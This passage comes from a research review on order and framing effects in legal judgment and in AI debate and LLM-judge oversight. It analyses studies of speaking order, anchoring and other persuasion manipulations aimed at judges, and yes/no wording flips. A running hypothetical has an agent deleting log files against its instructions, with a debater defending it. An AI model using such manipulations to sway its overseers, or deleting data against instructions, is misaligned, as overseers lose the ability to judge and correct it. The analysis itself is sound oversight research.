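The groups changed places. People who leaned towards guilty later gave higher estimates of guilt than others who had read the evidence in the same order. This doesn't show that stating their leaning affected their estimates, because some people are probably readier to believe in guilt, both midway and at the end.

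Before they knew about the case, participants had also rated the evidence as part of harmless stories, such as one about a witness who saw someone bring a colleague flowers. When they rated it again after the verdict, their ratings moved towards their verdicts by 4% to 5% of the scale, as coherence-based reasoning predicts. The shift was about the same in every order. So people changed their view of the evidence to fit their conclusions, but they could still change their first conclusion. Because the second ratings came after the verdict, they don't show when the shift happened.

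Maegherman and colleagues expected a primacy effect, with earlier evidence influencing judgments more than later evidence. They gave 407 law students a neutral summary of a murder case in which a taxi driver was shot in his car, followed by four pieces of evidence in two pairs. The evidence came from an eyewitness, a hair, a shoeprint and a security camera, and each piece had an incriminating and an exonerating version of roughly equal strength. The students rated the chance that the suspect was guilty, from 0 to 100, at three points.

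| Order of evidence | After the summary | After two pieces | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incriminating, then two exonerating | 46.4 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Two exonerating, then two incriminating | 48.0 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
| Alternating, ending with exonerating | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 |
| Alternating, ending with incriminating | 47.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

The students who saw the incriminating evidence last ended about 10 points higher than those who saw it first, a recency effect. The alternating groups ended about 12 points apart, although Maegherman and colleagues combined them in their main comparisons. Perhaps the very last item, rather than the last block of evidence, causes most of the effect.

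Order had no reliable effect on whether the students would convict. It also didn't change how important they said each kind of evidence had been, so they seem not to have noticed that the last pieces were swaying them. Maegherman and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been too weak to change a yes-or-no decision. Order did change verdicts in the second experiment by Engel and colleagues, so it seems to affect estimates of guilt more reliably than verdicts.

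Primacy and recency effects can also occur in the same case. Maegherman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charman and others in which participants read DNA evidence and an alibi. The first piece changed how they rated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall view of guilt. An early impression can therefore distort how a judge reads later evidence without deciding the outcome.

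### How often the judge has to answer

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the way people give their answers explains some of these conflicts. Their 159 participants read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The case included four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after each set of four.

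People who rated every piece of evidence gave an average final estimate of 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when it came first. Their verdicts showed the same recency effect. Among people who rated full sets, neither estimates nor verdicts differed reliably with the order.

In a second experiment, 93 other people rated the first set piece by piece and then saw the second set all at once. Their final estimates averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the prosecution first, a difference that could easily be chance. Recency seems to depend on judging the *last* set of evidence piece by piece. But each order had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of about five points.

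The belief-adjustment model predicts the step-by-step result. The result for full sets fits the story model better, and it goes against Hogarth and Einhorn's expectation that people would show recency in a complex task whether they answered step by step or after seeing the full set.

Qiao and Lagnado also tested whether participants' updates were consistent with their own judgments of the evidence. At each stage, participants said how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Bayes' rule combines those answers with their previous estimate of the probability of guilt to give the estimate they should have reached. Participants who answered after each piece of evidence came close to it. Those who saw all the prosecution's evidence and then all the defence's should have ended at 0.63 on average, but ended at 0.50.

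So the people whose individual steps looked most rational showed a recency effect. If they had followed Bayes' rule exactly at every step, order could have changed their final estimate only by changing how strong each piece of evidence seemed. That may be what happened, but small errors could also have added up over the eight steps.

Participants in Engel and colleagues' experiments who gave a single answer at the end still showed recency, so the response method does not fully explain the effect. They saw the evidence one piece at a time and could not look back, which may have led them to keep a running estimate without being asked for one. An overseer who wants to avoid recency should probably let the judge see the evidence together, and not just ask for fewer scores.

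### The same cases put to people and language models

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) used simplified versions of six real criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case opened with the charges, followed by one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. The participants were 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. They rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). For three cases they gave only a final rating, and for the other three they also gave one after the first part.

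Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, put English translations of the same cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Each model judged 720 randomly assigned combinations of case, order and number of ratings, with no memory of earlier ones. These are the average final ratings:

| Judge | Ratings requested | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
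|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| Humans | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |

All three showed a recency effect. GPT-5.2's was much smaller than the others', and some of its 0.23-point difference may be due to which cases appeared in each order. The effect remained for both models when Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case and combined the one-rating and two-rating trials.

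Legal training did not clearly protect people from order effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, order moved the ratings of laypeople by 0.21, judges by 0.14, prosecutors by 0.12 and attorneys by 0.08. The differences between groups were not statistically reliable, but the study included so few prosecutors and attorneys that it could have missed a real difference. The participants read printed booklets in their own time, so nobody could check that they read the parts in order. A supervised experiment with psychology students found the same recency effect.

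When people also had to rate guilt after the first part of the evidence, their final ratings moved further towards whatever came last. Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a model that uses probability rules from quantum mechanics. In the model, stating a belief changes it, which doesn't happen in ordinary probability theory. Engel and colleagues found no comparable effect when they asked which way people were leaning, but they asked for a choice between guilty and not guilty rather than a rating.

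With GPT-4o, by contrast, an intermediate rating raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and 1.27 when it came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may be anchoring on its own earlier answer. Simple anchoring doesn't fit well, though, because an intermediate rating given after the exonerating part was presumably low and should have pulled the final rating down, not up. With GPT-5.2, the intermediate rating affected the final one only when the incriminating part came last, raising it by 0.33 points.

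Bessis and colleagues then tried telling the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully and take their time, or to be ready to justify the rating with details of the case. The instruction to be careful reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, roughly a fifth of its usual size, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating did not reliably reduce GPT-4o's order effect, and it increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. Both models still showed an order effect under every instruction.

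This was a weak test of careful reasoning because the models had to reply with only a number. A judge that writes out its reasons first might behave differently. Reversing the evidence also moved each part to a different place in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of evidence order from a general tendency to give more weight to text near the end.

### Evidence order and the first description of the case

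The experiments in which recency appeared gave everyone the same description of the case before the evidence began. Engel and colleagues' mock jurors all read the same background, Maegherman and colleagues' students read the same neutral summary, and Qiao and Lagnado's participants read the same factual one. The Polish cases opened with the charges in both orders. If $F$ is the framing, these experiments compared

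$$P(G \mid e_1, e_2, F) \quad \text{with} \quad P(G \mid e_2, e_1, F).$$

None of them ran a framing swap, which would have kept the evidence in one order and changed $F$.

We can therefore infer little from recency effects in evidence about whether the first description has a lasting influence, since the two effects could easily occur together. Even when the exonerating part of a Polish case came first, the accusation had come before it, and everyone answered the accuser's question of whether this person committed the alleged crime. The problem may also be worse in AI oversight than in court. The law largely settles what a criminal court must decide, but perhaps nobody has told the overseer of the log files which question to ask.

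Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) varied both the order of the evidence and whether participants first received background information that suggested a motive. Spottswood reports that when participants judged guilt only at the end, evidence of innocence normally had more effect if it came first. When they had already received the background information, it had more effect if it came last. What a judge learns before the evidence can apparently reverse the order effect. But a motive is itself a reason to suspect someone, so the background information changed more than the framing.

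Park, Feigenson and Cheng tested the wording of opening statements more directly, by varying how the lawyers in a police officer's murder trial described a video that the jurors would then see. The prosecution's wording changed how responsible jurors thought the officer was, but not their verdicts. The verdicts had little room to change, since 89.5% of participants found the officer guilty even in the neutral condition. The defence's wording had no comparable effect on judgments of responsibility. The prosecution always spoke first, so its wording may have had more effect because jurors heard it first or because the wording itself was more powerful.

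## Who speaks first in AI debates

The judge of an AI debate may know only what the two debaters say about the case. In that case, whoever speaks first gives the judge their first account of it. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, people picked the right suspect 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when that debater spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from speaking order.

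### Four stories, each in one order

The 369 people in the analysis each judged one debate about a mystery story, such as one about a stolen necklace or a missing quarterback. They read the debate but not the story. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious.

Each side had three turns. The debaters first retold the case using facts that favoured their own side, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other's. Participants had to open the turns in order but could go back to earlier ones. They earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

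Each story had a fixed speaking order, and the table shows who spoke first. The accuracy figures cover only the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column comes from a mystery website where readers of the full stories had voted on whether each suspect was guilty.

| Story | Who opened | Judges who picked the culprit | Website votes on the culprit that said "guilty" |
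|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True side | 72% | 82% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True side | 66% | 58% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False side | 51% | 88% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False side | 29% | 66% |

The order effect is therefore a comparison between the top two stories and the bottom two. Let $\beta$ be the real effect of speaking first, and let $\bar d_{\text{top}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{bottom}}$ be the accuracy that each pair of stories would have had if half the judges had read each order. The experiment measures

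$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{true side first}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{true side second}} = \beta + (\bar d_{\text{top}} - \bar d_{\text{bottom}}).$$

No story appeared in both orders, so the data cannot separate the two terms on the right. Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided confounding by having the true side speak first in two stories and second in the other two. This means the first speaker isn't always the true side, but judges who read the briefcase story still always read the false side first. The regression in the appendix doesn't adjust for the story, since it predicts accuracy from speaking order alone.

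The reported 95% interval for the gap, 12 to 32 points, is also too narrow, because it treats the experiment as 369 separate tests of speaking order when there were only four stories to assign to an order. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, random assignment would still have put the true side first in both of the two easiest stories one time in six, producing a gap by chance.

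Two further results from the same data are consistent with a first-speaker advantage but add little evidence for it. In the debates without deliberate manipulation, accuracy was 75% when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. That comparison rests on 72 people reading four transcripts, one for each story, so one badly argued transcript could account for much of the difference. In the other debates, one side used a persuasive trick, and people chose that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This gap is another measure of the same preference for the first speaker, who won 58% of these debates overall, and the effect of speaking order still can't be separated from the effect of the story.

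The stories gave judges different kinds of clue. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Among people who explained their choice in that story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. In the two stories where the true side spoke first, 53 people relied mainly on physical evidence, compared with three in the other two.

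On the other hand, the website votes suggest that the bottom pair was, if anything, slightly easier for people who read the whole story. Six AI judges read the four unmanipulated transcripts and were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the transcripts in the bottom pair had made a weaker case for the truth, the AI judges should have done worse on them, unless they preferred the second speaker. A first-speaker advantage among the human judges is probably the better explanation, but 22 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

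### A debater who keeps returning to the opening

Liu and colleagues also tried to exploit the first impression with what they call the anchoring manipulation. A debater picks one reason from the opening and treats it as the reference point for everything later. The defender of the agent that deleted the log files might say that the ninety-day instruction deserves attention, but that the judge should weigh it against the crash that was an hour away. The debater still answers the opponent, then returns to the crash at the end. This is closer to framing than speaking order is, because the debater tells the judge what the other side's evidence has to outweigh.

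The manipulation shifted choices towards the debater who used it by 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 20.4. This shift is half the change in a debater's chance of winning when the manipulation moves from the opponent to that debater, so the full change is about 18 points. Only 74 people judged these debates, and the interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that this manipulation works.

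The evidence is stronger when anchoring is pooled with the other three manipulations, which were adding an extra supporting reason, using jargon and reasoning fallaciously. The pooled shift was 8.6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The anchoring estimate lies between the others, and there is no sign that the four differ, so returning to the opening may have worked no better than talking for longer.

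The first speaker won 71% of the unmanipulated debates, 67% of those where it used a manipulation, and 50% of those where the second speaker used one. In the raw percentages, then, manipulation didn't help the first speaker but brought the second speaker level with the first. Perhaps opening the debate had already given the first speaker most of the available benefit. But the 71% comes from the same four transcripts as before, so it may be too high.

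The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of the six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. This is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, since a debater trained to win would probably discard failed tactics too, but it is likely to exaggerate the effect of an ordinary attempt at persuasion. The researchers also left the opponent's turns unchanged from the unmanipulated debate, so the opponent had no chance to object to the new wording.

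Few people could identify the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased debating, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Of the 297 people who read manipulated debates, 88 named the right side and 33 named the right type of manipulation. Of the 74 whose debates used anchoring, 24 named the right side and 6 named the right type.

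The 88 people who correctly identified the biased debater had chosen that debater's side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But people were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so it is just as plausible that they were quicker to see bias in a debater they had already rejected. Those who identified the biased debater were about as accurate as the others, finding the culprit 52% of the time compared with 51%. Prior familiarity with that type of manipulation didn't help either.

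### The same arguments in both orders

A better way to test speaking order is to show judges the same arguments twice, with the two sides swapped the second time. Carro and colleagues did this with simultaneous debates about science and technology. In one example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it lost interest in them after research showed they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds. Neither copy had seen the other's argument from the same round when writing its own, so the researchers could swap the order without making any reply incoherent.

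Carro and colleagues told most of the AI judges to hold a belief about the general topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The belief was true in some cases and false in others. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement after the debate. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their figures with an assigned belief combine several ways of instilling it.

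| Judge | Assigned belief | True argument first | True argument second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 83.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 86.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Correct | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | False | 11.7% | 3.6% |
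| Gemma-3-4B | False | 27.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 7.1% | 9.1% |

All three open-weight models did much better when the true argument came first. Differences in topic can't explain this, since every topic appeared in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better when the true argument came second, but that difference could be due to chance.

The order of the arguments determined whether the debate made Llama more or less accurate. Without an assigned belief, Llama chose the true statement 74% of the time before reading the arguments. Reading the true argument first raised this to 83%, and reading it second lowered it to 42%. The average of the two orders, 63%, hides both changes. Gemma started at 72% and got worse in both orders. Averaging the orders cancels out its preference for the first argument, and the resulting 48% suggests that it could no longer tell the true argument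 from the false one.

It is less clear whether these models were responding to the order of the arguments or to the numbers in the answers. The judge had to answer "Statement 1" or "Statement 2", and the researchers measured the open-weight models' preferences from the probabilities they gave to those two answers. Carro and colleagues don't report whether the numbers changed when the arguments switched places. If they did, so that the first argument always went with "Statement 1", a model that tended to answer "Statement 1" would produce the same results as one that favored the argument it read first.

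These open-weight models are also small and now old. The result is a warning about using cheap models as judges, but Claude's results suggest that more capable models don't necessarily have the same problem. Carro and colleagues tested four other proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but report those models' results only for both orders combined.

### People and panels

The same paper does not split its human results by speaking order, so they cannot be used to test the first-speaker advantage in the detective stories. Debate did improve people's accuracy. Among 92 people who each read one debate, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. About 21% of them switched from false to true, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after, but people became much more confident.

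Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They took majority votes in groups of three people who had separately read debates on the same question. The majority's accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65%. In another experiment, groups talked in a chat room after reading the debate. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, and it was 62% after the discussion.

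Panels of AI judges gained less. The researchers gave each debate both to panels where most judges had been assigned a correct belief and to panels where most had been assigned a false one. Half of all the judges therefore had a false belief, and accuracy started near 50% in all but the mixed panels.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
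| Three copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, told to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from mixed models, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Conformity seems to account for part of this. In the three-copy panels with free discussion, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Discussion clearly helped only the larger mixed panels. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

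The panel results don't separate the two debate orders either, but there is little reason to expect voting to remove an order effect that all the judges share. Suppose each judge picks the first speaker 60% of the time, whatever the evidence, and the judges vote independently. A majority of three will pick the first speaker 65% of the time, and a majority of seven will pick them 71% of the time. Voting reduces errors that differ between judges, but here all the judges favor the first speaker because they read the arguments in the same order.

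Discussion also creates an order, since someone's comments must appear first. Carro and colleagues dealt with this in the AI panels by assigning places at random and reversing the order in the second round, so that each judge had the same average position across the two rounds.

### When the second speaker can reply

Earlier experiments suggested that AI judges favour the second speaker. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to prefer the second of two candidate answers and the side that spoke last in a debate. Both models are now long out of date. Most researchers running AI debates at the time, including Kenton and colleagues, used simultaneous turns and swapped the positions of the arguments. This cancels out a preference for one position but doesn't measure how strong it is.

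Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested sequential debate in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer. Four models debated each other in every pairing, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates. The second debater won significantly more than half of them in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 162 wins out of 290, or 56%, would be enough for significance, and most of the results were well above that.

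In sequential debate, the second debater has an advantage because it can answer more of its opponent's turns. Over three rounds, it can answer all three, while the opener can answer only the second debater's first two. In a simultaneous debate, each side can answer only the other's first two turns. Part of the second debater's success may therefore be deserved, because the judge read a better set of replies from that side.

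The set-up may have favoured the second debater for another reason. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose which position to defend. The researchers had written the description to clash with the model's own views, and the models often changed sides to suit it. The actual judge never received this description and was told to be objective. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the model that chose its position usually opened the debate, the opener would more often have been defending a position it didn't believe.

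The position itself mattered a lot. When different debaters repeated a sequential debate on the same question, the judge picked the same position 86% of the time on average. If either the first or the second speakers defended the more popular position more often, that could look like an effect of speaking order.

A comparison with simultaneous debates under the same judge would help to settle whether the right of reply explains Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for the debater placed second. Carro and colleagues ran such debates in 2025, but their main analysis averages over the two orders. If Haiku had also favoured the debater placed second in those debates, the right of reply could not be the whole explanation.

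*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a third arrangement. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim about COVID-19 was true. In each of three rounds, debater A spoke first, debater B spoke second, and the human judge could then question either of them. A judge who can ask questions depends less on what the first debater chose to discuss. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61% to 60% across the same number of consultancy sessions.

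Those figures compare debate with consultancy, so they don't show whether A or B had the advantage. But consultancy is the extreme case of speaking first, because there is no second speaker. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. Having an opponent protected many judges, whichever debater went first. In debates, between 12% and 20% of initially correct judges switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been, compared with between 27% and 41% in consultancy as a whole, including sessions where the consultant was right.

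### Why the direction changes

The results that can be compared by speaking order are these:

| Experiment | Judge | Could the second speaker answer the first within a round? | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | No | First speaker |
| Liu and colleagues | Six AI models, unmanipulated debates | No | Second speaker, in 15 of 24 verdicts |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Three small open-weight models | No | First speaker |
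| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Neither |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Second speaker |

In the detective-story debates, the researchers had the AI debaters write each rebuttal in response to a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation, not to the opponent's actual words. People read the turns one after another, so they saw the second speaker's rebuttal last, but it didn't answer the rebuttal just before it.

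That distinction explains part of the pattern. The second speaker had the last word in every row of the table, so if judges just gave more weight to what they read last, as people usually do with legal evidence, the second speaker should have done better throughout. But the second speaker had a strong advantage only where it could also answer more of the opponent's case, so the right of reply probably matters more than the last word alone.

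The effect of speaking first may also depend on what the judge already knows. The people judging the detective stories knew nothing about the crime beforehand, so the first retelling gave them their whole picture of it. The judges in the 2026 science debates chose a statement before reading any arguments, and many chose correctly. A first speaker presumably has less influence over a judge who already has a view. No experiment has varied judges' prior knowledge while keeping the debates the same.

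Judges respond differently to the same transcripts, so the protocol can't be the cause of the difference. Llama, Qwen and Gemma favoured the first argument in debates where Claude Sonnet 4 favoured neither the first nor the second. Prior knowledge doesn't obviously explain this either. Claude chose the true statement 85% of the time before the debate, but Llama and Gemma were not far behind, and Claude still favoured neither position when the researchers gave it a false belief. People and AI models also leaned in opposite directions on the unmanipulated detective debates, although 15 of 24 verdicts is weak evidence of any preference.

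The type of question may also have contributed. The questions in the 2025 debates had no correct answer, so the judge had less to check the arguments against and may have relied more on which objections went unanswered. That experiment also differed from the others in its judge, its debaters and the way it assigned positions, so nobody yet knows how much each difference contributed.

### What a first-speaker advantage leaves open

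Suppose an overseer judges a debate about the deleted log files and passes the run more often when the agent's defender speaks first. This could be framing capture, in which the overseer hears the question about space first, adopts it and weighs the ninety-day instruction as a point within it. But the overseer might never have adopted that question, and the disk readings might simply have made a stronger impression because they were on the first page. An AI judge might also produce the same result if it tends to choose whichever side is labeled "A".

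All three judges would produce the same order effect,

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{defender first}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{defender second}).$$

Swapping the speaking order moves the defender's question, facts and place in the transcript all at once, so it cannot show which of the three a judge is responding to. In the detective stories, the order also determined which side's selection of facts people read first.

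The debaters in these experiments also had little opportunity to compete over which question the judge should answer, because the researchers had already told the judge to decide which suspect was guilty or which statement was correct. In the log-file case, the two sides disagree about what the overseer should be asking. So the fact that Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts stayed steady when the order was swapped doesn't show that they would stay steady if the framing were swapped.

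## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

The question is worded before either debater speaks, and most protocols give nobody a turn to challenge the wording. Someone who writes "Was the deletion justified by the need for space?" on a review form does not necessarily favour the agent. They may have taken the wording from the agent's own report because it arrived first.

The effect of wording is easiest to prove with equivalent rewordings, harder with presuppositions and hardest with issue framing.

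### Questions that should get matching answers

The best-known demonstration with people is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version of the question, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the first programme. Other students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first programme.

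A careful reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so the two versions may not be perfectly equivalent. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for this ambiguity. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, used them to test 14 AI judges. For every item, each judge was asked in separate prompts whether the item had a certain property and whether it lacked it, as in "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A judge that gives the same answer to both questions has contradicted itself.

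The judges worked on four tasks. They checked 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for correct grammar. In the fourth, the jailbreak task, they checked whether each of 300 responses to harmful requests gave practical help. The table shows how often nine of the 14 judges contradicted themselves.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
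|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
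| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would contradict itself half the time, so the two judges that exceeded that rate must often have given the same answer whichever question they read. The best judges contradicted themselves far less, but chance doesn't explain their remaining contradictions, since GPT-5-mini changed its answer on only 0.8% of items when asked the same question again. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so current judges may be more consistent.

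In one case, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a response to a request for a video game that glorified war and violence against civilians. When Hwang and colleagues asked whether the response gave concrete guidance that would help someone make the game, GPT-5 answered yes, citing the shooter format, the realistic missions, the weapons and vehicles, and the morally ambiguous hero. When they asked whether the response avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also answered yes, because the response was only a generic description with no concrete steps. GPT-5 had therefore judged the same response both harmful and not harmful, depending on the question. Each reason sounds plausible alone, so an overseer who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

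Writing out their reasoning step by step before answering did not prevent the judges from making these contradictions. Researchers have proposed ways to remove wording effects, such as the debiasing method in *DeFrame* (2026), but this study tested its judges without any of them.

Contradictions can go in either direction, which matters to whoever writes the question. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of items on which a judge says yes to both questions, and $p_{00}$ the share on which it says no to both. The judge contradicts itself on $p_{11}+p_{00}$ of the items. It finds the property when it says yes to the positive question or no to the negative one. Using the positive question instead of the negative one therefore changes how often it finds the property by

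$$p_{11}-p_{00}.$$

Hwang and colleagues report half of this difference as a measure of how readily each judge agrees. For GPT-5 it was −1.38 percentage points, which works out to answering no to both questions on about 3.7% of the 3,300 items and yes to both on about 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B said yes to both on about 6.6% and no to both on about 1.8%. All four OpenAI models leaned towards no, and all four Llama models leaned towards yes, although the smallest Llama model barely did. The six Qwen models split evenly.

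Suppose an overseer reviews an agent using a judge that leans towards answering no. The agent gets the benefit of the doubt if the question on the review form is "Did the agent break its instructions?", but not if it is "Did the agent follow its instructions?" Perhaps such a judge treats each question as a claim that needs proof, and answers no when the evidence is borderline. That would make sense in court, where the law decides who has to prove what, but on a review form the burden of proof would depend on which verb the form's author chose.

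Smaller experiments have found similar effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. However, one prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than wording.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, kept the evidence more constant. Eight models answered pairs of patients' questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", using the same summaries of clinical trials for both. Another model recorded which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Answers to the two wordings agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question. The gap is small, and some pairs, such as "safe" and "dangerous", aren't exact opposites. But the trials cited overlapped almost as much between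 answers to different wordings as between answers to the same wording, so the wording seems to have changed what the models concluded more than which trials they relied on.

A person can reasonably reject both "should" and "should not", even though the two look well matched. An overseer might think that the agent was free to delete the logs but not obliged to. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models such pairs about 14 ethical dilemmas and counted disagreement with "They should not" as support for the action. By that count, four small open-weight models supported the action 24% of the time when they read "They should" and 77% when they read "They should not".

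Elkins and Chun acknowledge the gap in the logic but think it made little difference, because human coders found that only one of 198 responses called the action merely permissible. But the coders also found many hedges and abstentions, and the yes-or-no count overstated real support by 38%. The models were probably unstable, but less so than a jump from 24% to 77% suggests.

### Assumptions inside the question

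A question can also affect the answer by containing an assumption. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with another verb for some students. The average estimate was 34.0 miles per hour for "hit", 40.8 for "smashed into" and 31.8 for "contacted". The "smashed into" version mentions the smash only in a "when" clause, so a student who answers with a speed has already accepted that there was one.

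In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of another accident and returned a week later. Loftus and Palmer asked whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. About 32% of those who had read "smashed into" said yes, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit". These witnesses had to rely on memory, whereas an AI judge usually has the full record in its prompt and could check the question's assumption against it.

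Kim and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question can sway models even when they have the full record. Nine open-weight models read a full account of a legal, financial or medical case and chose among four labels. Experts had marked one label as correct. In one account, a customer wanted to sue a national chain and asked which office to name in the claim. The correct label was "courts". A slanted question could name a wrong label, as in "Is this a consumer question?" A slanted premise could mention a real detail that pointed to a wrong label, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with a shop that had closed.

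The nine models' accuracy on neutral questions ranged from 55% to 62%. The table gives their average accuracy on the slanted questions.

| What the researchers slanted | Towards the right label | Towards a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| The premise | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Both | 82.1% | 47.3% |

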